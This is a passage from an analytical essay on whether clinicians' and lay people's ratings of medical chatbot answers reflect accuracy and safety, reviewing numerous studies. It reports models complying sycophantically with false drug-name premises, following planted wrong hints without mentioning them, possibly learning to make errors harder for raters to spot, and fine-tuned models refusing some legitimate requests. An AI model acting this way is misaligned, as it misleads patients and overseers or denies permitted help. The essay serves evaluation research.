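| Refusing to answer, or sending the patient to a doctor | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The researchers describe length, clarity and completeness as surface features and conclude that these outweigh safety. The difference between 75% and 73% is weak evidence for that, especially since one group has three features and the other has two. The groups also contain much of the same information. If they were unrelated, combining them should improve the predictions a lot, but adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness only raises the average probability from 73% to 83%. Clinicians who score an answer as accurate usually also score it as clear and complete.

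Completeness isn't really a surface feature in medicine either. The answer that told the man on warfarin to stop taking ibuprofen was incomplete because it ignored his bruises. A clinician who rejected it for that reason would be protecting the patient, but in this analysis the rejection would count towards the surface features.

Clinicians' own explanations give more support to the idea that surface features influence ratings. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians typed in their own questions and chose between answers from two randomly selected models. By 1 November 2025, they had recorded 1,571 preferences across 12 models. They cited depth and detail, and clarity of presentation, more often than accuracy as reasons for their choices. Accuracy may matter less to them than one would hope, or both answers may usually have seemed accurate, so that they chose on other grounds. Length and formatting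 alone don't seem to explain the results, since the ranking of the models stayed stable when the researchers controlled for both.

### Patients and clinicians on the same conversation

One way to avoid a single person's halo effect is to get the two scores from different people. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparison* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The researchers work at Google, and the chatbot used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Between 19 November 2025 and 15 May 2026, 802 US adults had 866 conversations, either with a chatbot that followed a structured plan or with one that had only minimal instructions.

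Users filled in a survey after 460 of the conversations, rating how prepared, confident and satisfied they felt, among other things. Three primary care doctors divided 272 conversations among themselves, and one doctor reviewed each. They scored every stage, such as gathering information or writing the summary, for medical safety, appropriateness and comprehensiveness, and some stages also for how well they fitted the patient's situation. This produced 17 clinical ratings to compare with five survey questions, or 85 pairs of scores.

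Nearly all the Spearman coefficients were between −0.3 and 0.3, and Tan and colleagues report that none was significant. They tested whether each correlation exceeded 0.3, their threshold for a moderate association, rather than whether it differed from 0. A real correlation of 0.2 would therefore count as "not significant" however many people took part. The study found no strong link between users' and doctors' ratings, but it didn't rule out a weaker one.

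The coefficients might also be low for ordinary reasons. Only one doctor scored each conversation, and those scores were probably noisy and mostly high. The researchers couldn't calculate a correlation for the safety of the written summaries because every summary scored 5 out of 5. A correlation coefficient divides by the spread of each set of scores, and the spread of the safety scores was zero. These data can't show whether users would have been less satisfied with a dangerous summary, because the doctors considered none of the summaries dangerous.

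The researchers conclude that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. This is a sensible rule, but their correlations support it only weakly.

The doctors' own scores were more closely related to each other. Tan and colleagues call a conversation highly reliable if every rating for safety and appropriateness was at least 4, and highly useful if every rating for comprehensiveness and fit was at least 4. These counts cover the 189 conversations with the structured chatbot and are calculated from the published percentages.

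| | Highly useful | Less useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable | 122 | 45 | 167 |
| Less reliable | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 127 | 62 | 189 |

Phi for this table is 0.34 (approximate interval 0.21 to 0.46), and 0.35 for the 83 conversations with the minimally instructed chatbot. Only 4% of the highly useful conversations fell short on reliability, compared with 27% of the others. This is encouraging, but the same doctor gave all the scores for a conversation, so the correlation may be partly a halo effect. The correlation also can't be compared directly with the users' figures, because feeling prepared for an appointment is different from receiving a comprehensive answer.

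### When software supplies a score

Software can easily produce thousands of scores, but the way the scores are defined can itself create a correlation. In *Truth, Trust, and Trouble*, Azeez, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models that are now outdated (Mistral-7B, BioMistral-7B-DARE and AlpaCare-13B) on 1,077 true-or-false statements about anatomy. An answer counted as honest if the source texts supported it, and as helpful if it was relevant, sufficiently complete and similar in meaning to the reference answer.

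The paper reports each model's honesty and helpfulness on two sets of questions, one made from templates and one written by a language model. The Pearson correlation across these six pairs of scores is 0.98. The task makes a high correlation likely. When the only possible replies are "true" and "false", a reply that matches the reference tends to count as both honest and helpful, and one that doesn't tends to count as neither. Such a test can't include an answer that is accurate but useless, like the evasive one about ibuprofen.

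The scores also need checking. BioMistral's honesty score is 0.91 on one set and 0.88 on the other, but 0.84 overall. Any average of the two would fall between 0.88 and 0.91.

Azeez and colleagues report correlations of 0.81 for honesty, 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.68 for harmlessness. Each one compares people's scores for a quality with the software's scores for the same quality, so it shows how well the software's scores agree with the annotators', not whether honest answers are helpful.

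Automatic scores can fail badly at imitating expert ratings. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024), people with graduate degrees in medicine or healthcare scored GPT-4's explanations for 30 exam-style questions. Most of the automatic scores had little or no correlation with theirs. The model and the scoring methods are old, but a newer study also found that software results conflicted with clinicians' judgments.

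Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, compared ChatGPT with MIND, a model they had developed to answer patients' questions about psychiatric drugs. They used answers from mid-2025 to 38 questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. MIND scored higher than ChatGPT on all six qualities in an automated rubric, including accuracy and safety. Ten psychiatrists, who didn't know which model had written each answer, disagreed with the rubric's results.

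| Psychiatrists' judgment | MIND | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| Complete | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| Safe | 83.9% | 83.4% |
| Preferred | 42.4% | 57.6% |

The psychiatrists preferred the model that was rated more accurate but less complete, although two models are far too few for a meaningful correlation. The psychiatrists also agreed with one another only slightly. Without an independent fact check, we can't tell whether their ratings or the rubric scores correctly identified the more accurate model.

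Hish and colleagues also report a correlation relevant to safety, between whether an answer told the patient to consult a doctor and whether the psychiatrists thought the question needed one. The Spearman coefficients were 0.141 for MIND and 0.234 for ChatGPT, and neither was significant. With 38 questions, the confidence intervals are roughly −0.2 to 0.4 and −0.1 to 0.5. The psychiatrists thought most of the questions needed a doctor, so restricted range may again partly explain the low coefficients.

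*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* compares whether models chose the right answers to medical questions with how experts rated their reasoning, and reports an average Pearson coefficient of 0.436. The researchers note that a model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, or the wrong one through reasoning that is partly valid. The exam's answer key is an outside standard of accuracy because raters can't influence it, but sound reasoning on an exam question is very different from helpfulness to a patient.

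### The closest to an independent check

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing clinicians' opinions with an independent check. Its software, FAITH, looks up claims in a knowledge graph, which is a network of medical concepts and the relationships between them. The graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System, which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies and has over 23 million relationships among 3.4 million concepts.

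GPT-4o splits an answer into claims with a subject, a relationship and an object, such as "ibuprofen", "raises the risk of" and "bleeding". The software finds the subject and the object in the graph and looks for the shortest path between them. A claim scores well if the path is short, if the relationships along it are similar in meaning to the claim's, and if it doesn't run through general concepts that are connected to almost everything. Each claim gets a score from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported), and the answer's score is the average.

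Zhou and colleagues tested the method on answers from five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, all now outdated. They report that its scores correlated considerably better with clinicians' judgments than the scores from earlier automatic methods did. They didn't train the software on clinicians' ratings, and its evidence comes from sources other than the clinicians, so its scores could have differed from their judgments.

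However, the researchers were using the clinicians' ratings to test FAITH, so any disagreement between the two counted against FAITH. To find out whether clinicians' ratings are a good guide to accuracy, someone would have to establish that the fact check is right and then count the wrong answers that clinicians rated highly.

FAITH isn't ready for that role. It drops any claim whose concepts it can't find in the graph, so it may skip the obscure facts that clinicians are also least likely to know. Like factual precision, its score doesn't count omissions or give dangerous errors extra weight.

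## Why wrong answers can be rated well

A wrong answer can get a good rating because the rater misses the error, or notices it but cares more about something else. Clinicians on MOOVE rarely chose an answer they had scored lower for accuracy, so unnoticed errors are probably the bigger problem, at least among clinicians. An error is easier to miss when the answer is well written, cites a source or fits what the rater already believes.

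### Confidence, length and usefulness

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording makes errors harder to spot. They instructed language models to write more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to rate the text and mark its mistakes. The crowdworkers trusted assertive text more and were less likely to spot factual errors in it. The models are outdated, the tasks weren't medical and the raters weren't doctors, so the experiment doesn't show how often confident wording misleads clinicians.

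There is some evidence that length misleads expert raters. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians scored other physicians' short replies lower for correctness when judging each reply as a whole than when judging it sentence by sentence.

Patients and parents don't necessarily like long answers, though. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 191 US caregivers of children. Each read six answers from GPT-4o (now outdated) to questions about common childhood infections. The researchers told the model to write in a brief, formal, evidence-based or empathetic style. Of 415 negative comments, 120 were about excessive length, the most common complaint, but 116 were about too little detail. Caregivers who wanted more detail often wanted something specific, such as when to see a doctor, where the information came from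 or why the advice made sense.

Before reading any answers, the caregivers rated accuracy and credibility as the most important of eight qualities. They then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on each quality and on overall satisfaction. The table shows how well each quality predicted satisfaction when the other seven scores stayed the same. An odds ratio of 2 means that one more point on a quality doubled the odds of a higher satisfaction score.

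| Quality | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95 to 3.27 |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 | 1.69 to 2.73 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 | 1.38 to 2.36 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43 to 2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19 to 1.94 |
| Empathy | 1.48 | 1.27 to 1.72 |
| Clarity | 1.45 | 1.14 to 1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 | 0.82 to 1.33 |

Usefulness ranked first and accuracy third, but their intervals overlap, so the order could differ in another sample. More seriously, "accuracy" here means how correct an answer seemed to the caregiver. The researchers left out qualities that take medical expertise to judge, such as agreement with guidelines. A false statement that sounded right could therefore have raised satisfaction as much as a true one.

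The caregivers often welcomed a disclaimer when the answer dealt with doses or serious symptoms, but some found disclaimers redundant or patronising when the question seemed routine. A parent who doesn't recognise that a symptom is serious will think the question is routine, and may rate an answer lower for including a warning she needs.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Citations should help doctors catch errors, because doctors can read the sources themselves. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers the question and lists the passages it used. The researchers registered their plan in June 2026, but CORA used Llama-4 Scout to write the answers, an older open model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

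In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

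This table, calculated from the published counts, separates the decisions by whether CORA was right.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians correct alone | Physicians correct with CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians did considerably worse than they had alone. This had little effect on the overall result because CORA was usually right. A physician who copied CORA every time would have been right 87.5% of the time, so it's hard to argue that these physicians relied on it too much overall, although they did rely on it too much in the cases where it was wrong.

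The cited passages seem to be part of the reason. The next table covers only the decisions where exactly one of CORA and the physician was right at first.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

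When a passage seemed to support CORA, physicians were more than twice as likely to accept a correction they needed, but much less likely to resist a wrong answer. Apparent support went with 93 corrections and 15 harmful switches. This is a good result on average, but not for patients whose physician gave up a right answer.

Supportive citations were a useful but imperfect sign that CORA's answer was correct. Three physicians judged the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of them saw support, and on 65.8% of the others. These percentages imply 24 wrong answers, 11 of which had a citation that the majority found supportive. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question.

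The study doesn't prove that the citations caused the physicians to switch. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing might have been more likely both to see support in the passages and to change their minds. The figures for resisting wrong answers are also based on only 48 decisions, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without CORA. Six of the 23 harmful changes appear, from the counts, to have come when CORA agreed with the physician's original, correct answer, so some changes were probably slips or second thoughts.

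Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that gives better evidence of cause and effect. In it, citations raised people's trust in answers even when the citations were picked at random. The participants weren't experts. They also reported their trust instead of making decisions with the answers, but a helpfulness rating is a self-report too. The physicians in the CORA study had to judge every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted. A clinician who only has to rate an answer from 1 to 5 has less reason to open the source, and may give credit for a citation without reading it.

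The researchers used only questions for which another language model judged that the search had found sufficient evidence, which favoured CORA. Only 45.5% of the 4,855 questions they had collected met this condition. With weaker evidence, CORA might be wrong more often, and the balance between help and harm could be worse.

### Errors that survive a doctor's review

Doctors can also miss errors when their job is to correct the text. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote notes using drafts from a language model. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in. The physicians rated the tool highly for consistency, coherence and saving time, and had moderate concerns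 about patient safety.

One invented detail is far too little evidence to estimate how often doctors miss such errors. This one was probably easy to catch, because a patient's record should show whether anyone applied a splint. A clinician who rates an answer to a stranger's question has no record to check it against.

The six omissions may have been harmless. Of the 36 notes that the physicians wrote without the model, 21 left out the same items, which suggests that the physicians didn't think them important. But most doctors could overlook something that matters, so this comparison can't settle whether the omissions were harmless.

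*For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Some errors remained, and the paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to find.

### What lay readers can judge

Most patients know much less medicine than the clinicians who rate answers in studies, so they have to judge an answer largely by how sensible it seems. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared lay people's ratings of accurate and less accurate answers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), a preprint of a study that NEJM AI published in 2025. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, which is now long outdated, answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's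 answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

The study had three experiments with about 100 people in each. In the first, participants could not tell GPT-3's answers from the doctors'. They guessed right about half the time and were just as confident when wrong. In the second, 96 participants rated answers without knowing the source. They imagined being the patient and scored most qualities from 1 to 5.

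| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on every measure, although the differences were not statistically significant. Clarity might explain this, because participants found both kinds of GPT-3 answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which had typing errors and abrupt sentences. All three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length doesn't explain the higher scores.

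But an answer could be labeled "low accuracy" if most of the physicians were merely unsure about it, so the label doesn't always mean the answer was false. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers, which may have made them harsher. When six other physicians judged GPT-3's answers and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The two panels had different members, so knowing the source may not fully explain why their judgments differed. Still, some of the low-accuracy answers may have been about as good as the doctors' answers, in which case the participants were right to rate them alike.

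The participants gave the high-accuracy answers better average scores than the low-accuracy ones on all four measures, but the differences were worryingly small. Their average willingness to follow the advice, for example, differed by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with models from 2025. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians scored the 90 answers for accuracy, potential harm and other qualities. Ten lay people scored them for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and clarity about what the reader should do. Neither group knew which model had written which answer.

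| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Trustworthiness (lay people) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (lay people) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Correlation between accuracy and trustworthiness | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The physicians judged ChatGPT-5 clearly more accurate than the other two models, while the lay people trusted all three about equally. The lay people also found ChatGPT-5 the hardest to understand. Among ChatGPT-5's own answers, the more accurate ones tended to be harder to understand (the correlation between accuracy and ease of understanding was −0.37). Doctors may prefer the qualifications and technical details that make an answer hard for everyone else to understand.

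The correlations between accuracy and trust are imprecise because each covers only 30 answers. The 95% interval is roughly −0.3 to 0.4 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.1 to 0.7 for Gemini, so the models' true correlations may not differ. The scores were also noisy, with a reliability of 0.49 for the physicians' averages and 0.50 for the lay people's. By the attenuation formula, even a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.5, so Gemini's 0.47 is close to the highest value we could expect. For ChatGPT-5 and Claude, the researchers could infer very little about accuracy from lay trust.

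Trust was more closely related to logic. The correlation between lay people's trust and physicians' scores for logical consistency was 0.50 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.45 for Gemini. It is reasonable for lay readers to look for logic, but a logical answer can still start from a false fact. For example, an answer that wrongly assumes ibuprofen is safe with warfarin could logically recommend ibuprofen to a man who takes warfarin and has back pain.

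Raters' education may affect their ratings. In *DiaGuide-LLM*, the diabetes study, participants with less education rated GPT-4o above the healthcare professionals for knowledge, helpfulness and empathy, while those with at least four years of higher education rated it above them only for helpfulness and empathy. The differences were small. Nobody checked the answers against medical evidence, so we can't tell whether the more educated participants had noticed errors or were simply stricter raters.

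### Answers that agree with the user

Some wrong answers start with a mistake in the question. Suppose the man on warfarin asks a chatbot to explain why Nurofen is safer for him than ibuprofen. Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen, so the right reply is that they are the same drug and he should take neither. If the chatbot instead gives three plausible reasons, he gets the explanation he asked for and may well rate the answer as helpful.

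This tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested it in *When helpfulness backfires* with 50 pairs of brand and generic drug names. Their earlier work had shown that the five models could match such names almost perfectly. One request, according to the Mass General Brigham press release *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, was for a note telling people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol had new side effects. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, also called paracetamol.

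GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B with 47. Llama3-70B rejected the most, but only 21 (42%). (The press release mistakenly gives 42% as the lowest compliance rate.) The models had the knowledge to reject the requests, so a test of medical knowledge would not have revealed the problem.

Changing the instructions helped a great deal. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4o and GPT-4 rejected 31 and 32 of the 50 requests, though the Llama models hardly changed. When the prompt also told the models to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each rejected 47 requests and gave the right reason. Llama3-70B rejected 46 and GPT-4o-mini 31. Llama3-8B refused most requests but often didn't explain why. This fix has limited use in practice because whoever writes the prompt has to foresee which fact the user will get wrong.

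The researchers also fine-tuned two models, training them further on 300 examples of illogical requests with suitable refusals. They then tested the models on cancer drugs that were not in the training examples. GPT-4o-mini went from rejecting 12 of 100 illogical requests to rejecting all 100, and Llama3-8B went from 30 to 99. The models' scores on general and medical knowledge tests barely changed.

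The improved models also refused some legitimate requests. Of 20 such requests, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and the fine-tuned Llama3-8B only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance, partly because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests is a small sample, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of sensible questions would frustrate a lot of patients, and raters would probably mark it down.

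All five models are now outdated, so these rates are weak evidence about today's chatbots. Afolabi and colleagues ran a related test on their three newer models. They added a line to each of 100 exam questions stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Their accuracy fell from around 90% to 26%, 20% and 13%, respectively.

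The test shows that models can give up a right answer because of a hint in the prompt. Following the hint isn't quite the same as agreeing with a mistaken patient, because the hint could look like reliable information from whoever wrote the exam. A rater might not notice that the hint had changed an answer, because ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned it in the short explanations they gave with their answers. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed it just as often when it did as when it didn't.

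Both studies show that models write answers that confirm a user's false belief. These users will probably like such answers, but neither study measured how they rated them.

### What happens when models learn from ratings

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. Ratings from people who recognise medical errors should make a model more accurate, but this training does not penalise errors that the raters miss.

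Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Clinicians spot the error in 20 of the wrong answers and reject them, but approve the other 80, including 10 that are wrong. The developer then trains the model until the clinicians approve every answer, which could happen in two very different ways.

| | Approved by clinicians | Right | Wrong but approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 70 | 10 |
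| After training, if the model corrects the 20 errors | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After training, if the model only makes them harder to spot | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The clinicians approve every answer in both cases, so the developer can't tell from ratings alone which one has happened. The developer can't calculate a correlation either, because all the ratings are now the same. Even if the correlation was strong before the training, the developer couldn't learn anything from it about the errors that remain.

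There is evidence that training can encourage qualities people like at the expense of accuracy. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four tasks and concluded that it probably came from the way developers train such models. Hosking and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive, which would matter because their raters noticed fewer errors in assertively worded answers. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues, without experimental evidence, that training might encourage sycophancy because a model can appear more helpful if it assumes that the user is right.

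The closest medical evidence comes from Baichuan, whose earlier model became more likely to make false statements as it learned to satisfy rubrics. Software applied those rubrics, so the effect may be smaller when clinicians give the ratings.

Training on clinicians' ratings may have made medical errors harder for clinicians to spot, but this is still conjecture. A developer could test it by having independent checkers identify errors in a model's answers before and after such training, and measuring what share of those errors clinicians catch each time. In the example, clinicians caught 20 of the 30 errors before training. If they caught a much smaller share of a similar mix of errors afterwards, the training would have made the model's errors harder for them to spot.

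## Why a correlation is not evidence of safety

The argument from correlation to safety goes like this. Clinicians give accurate answers higher ratings, and accurate answers seldom hurt anyone, so it is safe to follow an answer that clinicians rate highly. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because a correlation doesn't pass reliably from one pair of measures to the next. If ratings have a correlation of *a* with accuracy, and accuracy has a correlation of *b* with safety, the correlation between ratings and safety can be anywhere from

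*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) to *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* and *b* are both 0.6, the range is −0.28 to 1. The lower limit is above zero only if *a*² + *b*² is more than 1, as when both correlations are 0.75. A negative correlation is unlikely in practice, since dangerous advice is usually inaccurate too, but a weak correlation is quite possible.

Even a very strong correlation between ratings and accuracy may give no information about harm. Liu and colleagues tested five models on gestational hypertension and published quality ratings, accuracy scores and a count of harmful answers for each model.

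| Model | Median quality rating (1 to 5) | Average accuracy (1 to 5) | Answers judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 4.85 | 0 of 20 |
| Doubao | 3 | 4.15 | 0 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 4.10 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini | 2 | 4.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Wenxin Yiyan | 1 | 3.10 | 0 of 20 |

Pearson's coefficient for the two columns of scores is 0.96. A hospital could reasonably conclude that GPT-5 was more accurate than Wenxin Yiyan on these questions, but it couldn't tell which model is least likely to harm a patient, because the last column is all zeros.

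In *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' answers about primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder that raises blood pressure. They rightly warn that differences in quality scores don't establish that one chatbot is more factually accurate or clinically better than another.

### A few errors can do most of the harm

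An accuracy score usually counts errors, but the harm to patients depends mostly on the few serious ones. In the invented set of 1,000 answers, the clinician could have liked all 20 dangerous answers without changing the correlation.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tried to measure potential harm directly. They took 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, ten from each of ten specialties. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm).

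The first version, from December 2025, covers 31 models, none of them current. The worst made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 9%. A 2026 version covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, and their rates range from 2.9% to 24.6%. The models and the main score changed between versions, so the two ranges don't show a trend.

Most of the severe errors were omissions. The abstract of the first version gives omissions as 76.6% of errors, but the results show that this is their share of severe errors. Omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors. In the later version, they account for over 80% of severe errors. This is partly due to the test's design, since a program that picked actions at random also had a high share of omissions among its severe errors (63.9%), though the models' share was clearly higher.

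The NOHARM results also show that a measure of precision can mislead badly when omissions matter. The Restraint score, which resembles factual precision, is the share of a model's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate rather than uncertain. The Completeness score is the share of cases in which the model recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. Of the 31 models, o3 mini had the highest Restraint (69.3%) and the lowest Completeness (28.2%), so anyone choosing by Restraint alone would have picked a model that left out at least one of these actions in almost three out of four cases.

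Errors of commission don't always stand out either. In one published example, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and her doctor asks whether she can continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan is to give the next infusion slowly, with drugs beforehand to dampen the reaction and checks every 15 minutes. GPT-5.5's plan is to cancel the dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one. Its precautions all sound sensible, and a checker who went through it claim by claim might object only to the decision to give the next infusion, which could kill her.

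One remedy is to weight errors by severity. The later version of NOHARM counts a severe error as 24 mild ones and a moderate error as eight. A model with ten mild errors would then score better than a model with one severe error, but it would score worse if all errors counted equally. The researchers chose these weights because they gave stable rankings, not because anyone had measured that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

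Averages can hide serious failures even when the scale measures severity. *IatroBench* grades the harm caused by omissions on a scale of 0 to 4. In nine scenarios about harm reduction, which means making a risky behaviour less dangerous, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 and Llama 4 averaged 2.2, so GPT-5.2 looks somewhat safer. But GPT-5.2 scored the maximum of 4 in one scenario, while Llama 4 never scored above 3. The 4 appears to come from a single response, so it is weak evidence about the model, but someone responsible for patients would want to know about a result like that.

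### Safer models and popular models

Wu and colleagues also compared the first 31 models' Safety scores, which weight harm by severity, with their results on other tests. The abstract reports a moderate correlation of 0.61 to 0.64 with AI and medical knowledge benchmarks. These figures are for GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and LMArena, a ranking based on the public's choices between pairs of answers. MedQA, the medical exam in the comparison, correlated significantly only with Restraint, not with Safety. No benchmark correlated significantly with Completeness.

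The correlation between popularity on LMArena and safety is 0.64, which suggests that the models people prefer tend to be safer. With 31 models, the 95% interval would be about 0.4 to 0.8. Most voters were not clinicians, and most were not asking about medicine, so the correlation might be higher for doctors' preferences, or it might only reflect that newer models are better at nearly everything.

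The correlation is useful for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether any of them is safe enough. If every model did twice as much harm, the coefficient would still be 0.64.

The rates of severe harm also call for caution. The cases had puzzled a doctor enough to ask a specialist, so they are harder than most patients' questions. The LLM judge that marked the answers was also strict, often counting an omission when a model implied an action without stating it. Wu and colleagues say that the rates are indicators for this set of cases, not estimates of how often patients come to harm.

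A strategy of doing nothing, included for comparison, led to potential severe harm in about 29% of cases in the first version and 37% in the later one. Every language model did better. For a patient who would otherwise get no advice, even a flawed answer may be an improvement.

### No harmful answers in a hundred

A study that finds no harmful answers hasn't shown that the risk is zero. If each answer has a probability *p* of being harmful, and the answers are independent, the probability of seeing no harmful answers in *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

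upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For Liu and colleagues' 100 answers, this comes to 2.95%. If the true rate were 2.95%, one in 20 studies of that size would still find no cases. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives approximately the same figure.

*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports a similar result for a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers from ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity contained something inaccurate or misleading, but the researchers judged none potentially harmful.

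| Answers | Harmful | 95% upper bound, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, all five models | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Hypertension, any one model | 0 of 20 | 13.9% |
| Wrist injury, all four chatbots | 0 of 44 | 6.6% |
| Wrist injury, any one chatbot | 0 of 11 | 23.8% |

Patients normally use one chatbot, so the bounds that matter to them are those for a single model, and these are too high to be reassuring.

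The bound for all five models together is also too optimistic. Five models answered the same 20 questions, and a question that is easy for one is probably easy for the others. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent answers would carry the same information. If *m* answers share each question and their results have an intraclass correlation of *r*,

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

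In NOHARM, this correlation was between 0.5 and 0.85 for variants of the same case. With *r* = 0.5, the 100 answers about hypertension would provide as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent answers, and the upper bound would be nearly 9%.

All of this assumes that the checker recognises every harmful answer. Only one obstetrician-gynaecologist judged the hypertension answers, and if they missed half of the harmful ones, the bound of 2.95% would double to 5.9%.

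Ruling out rarer harms takes much larger samples. To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a researcher would need about 3,000 independent answers with no harmful ones. If one were harmful, the bound would rise to about 0.16%, and bringing it back down to one in 1,000 would take roughly 4,700 answers with only that one failure. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 300,000 harmful answers a week if each of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT weekly asked just one.

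### The choice of questions

Several of the questions about hypertension gave a model little opportunity to cause harm. One was about the definition of gestational hypertension and when in pregnancy doctors diagnose it, and another was about its main mechanisms. A wrong answer to either wouldn't usually change what a pregnant woman does next. A question about whether she can wait until Monday to see a doctor about a headache and blurred vision would be a much better test of safety.

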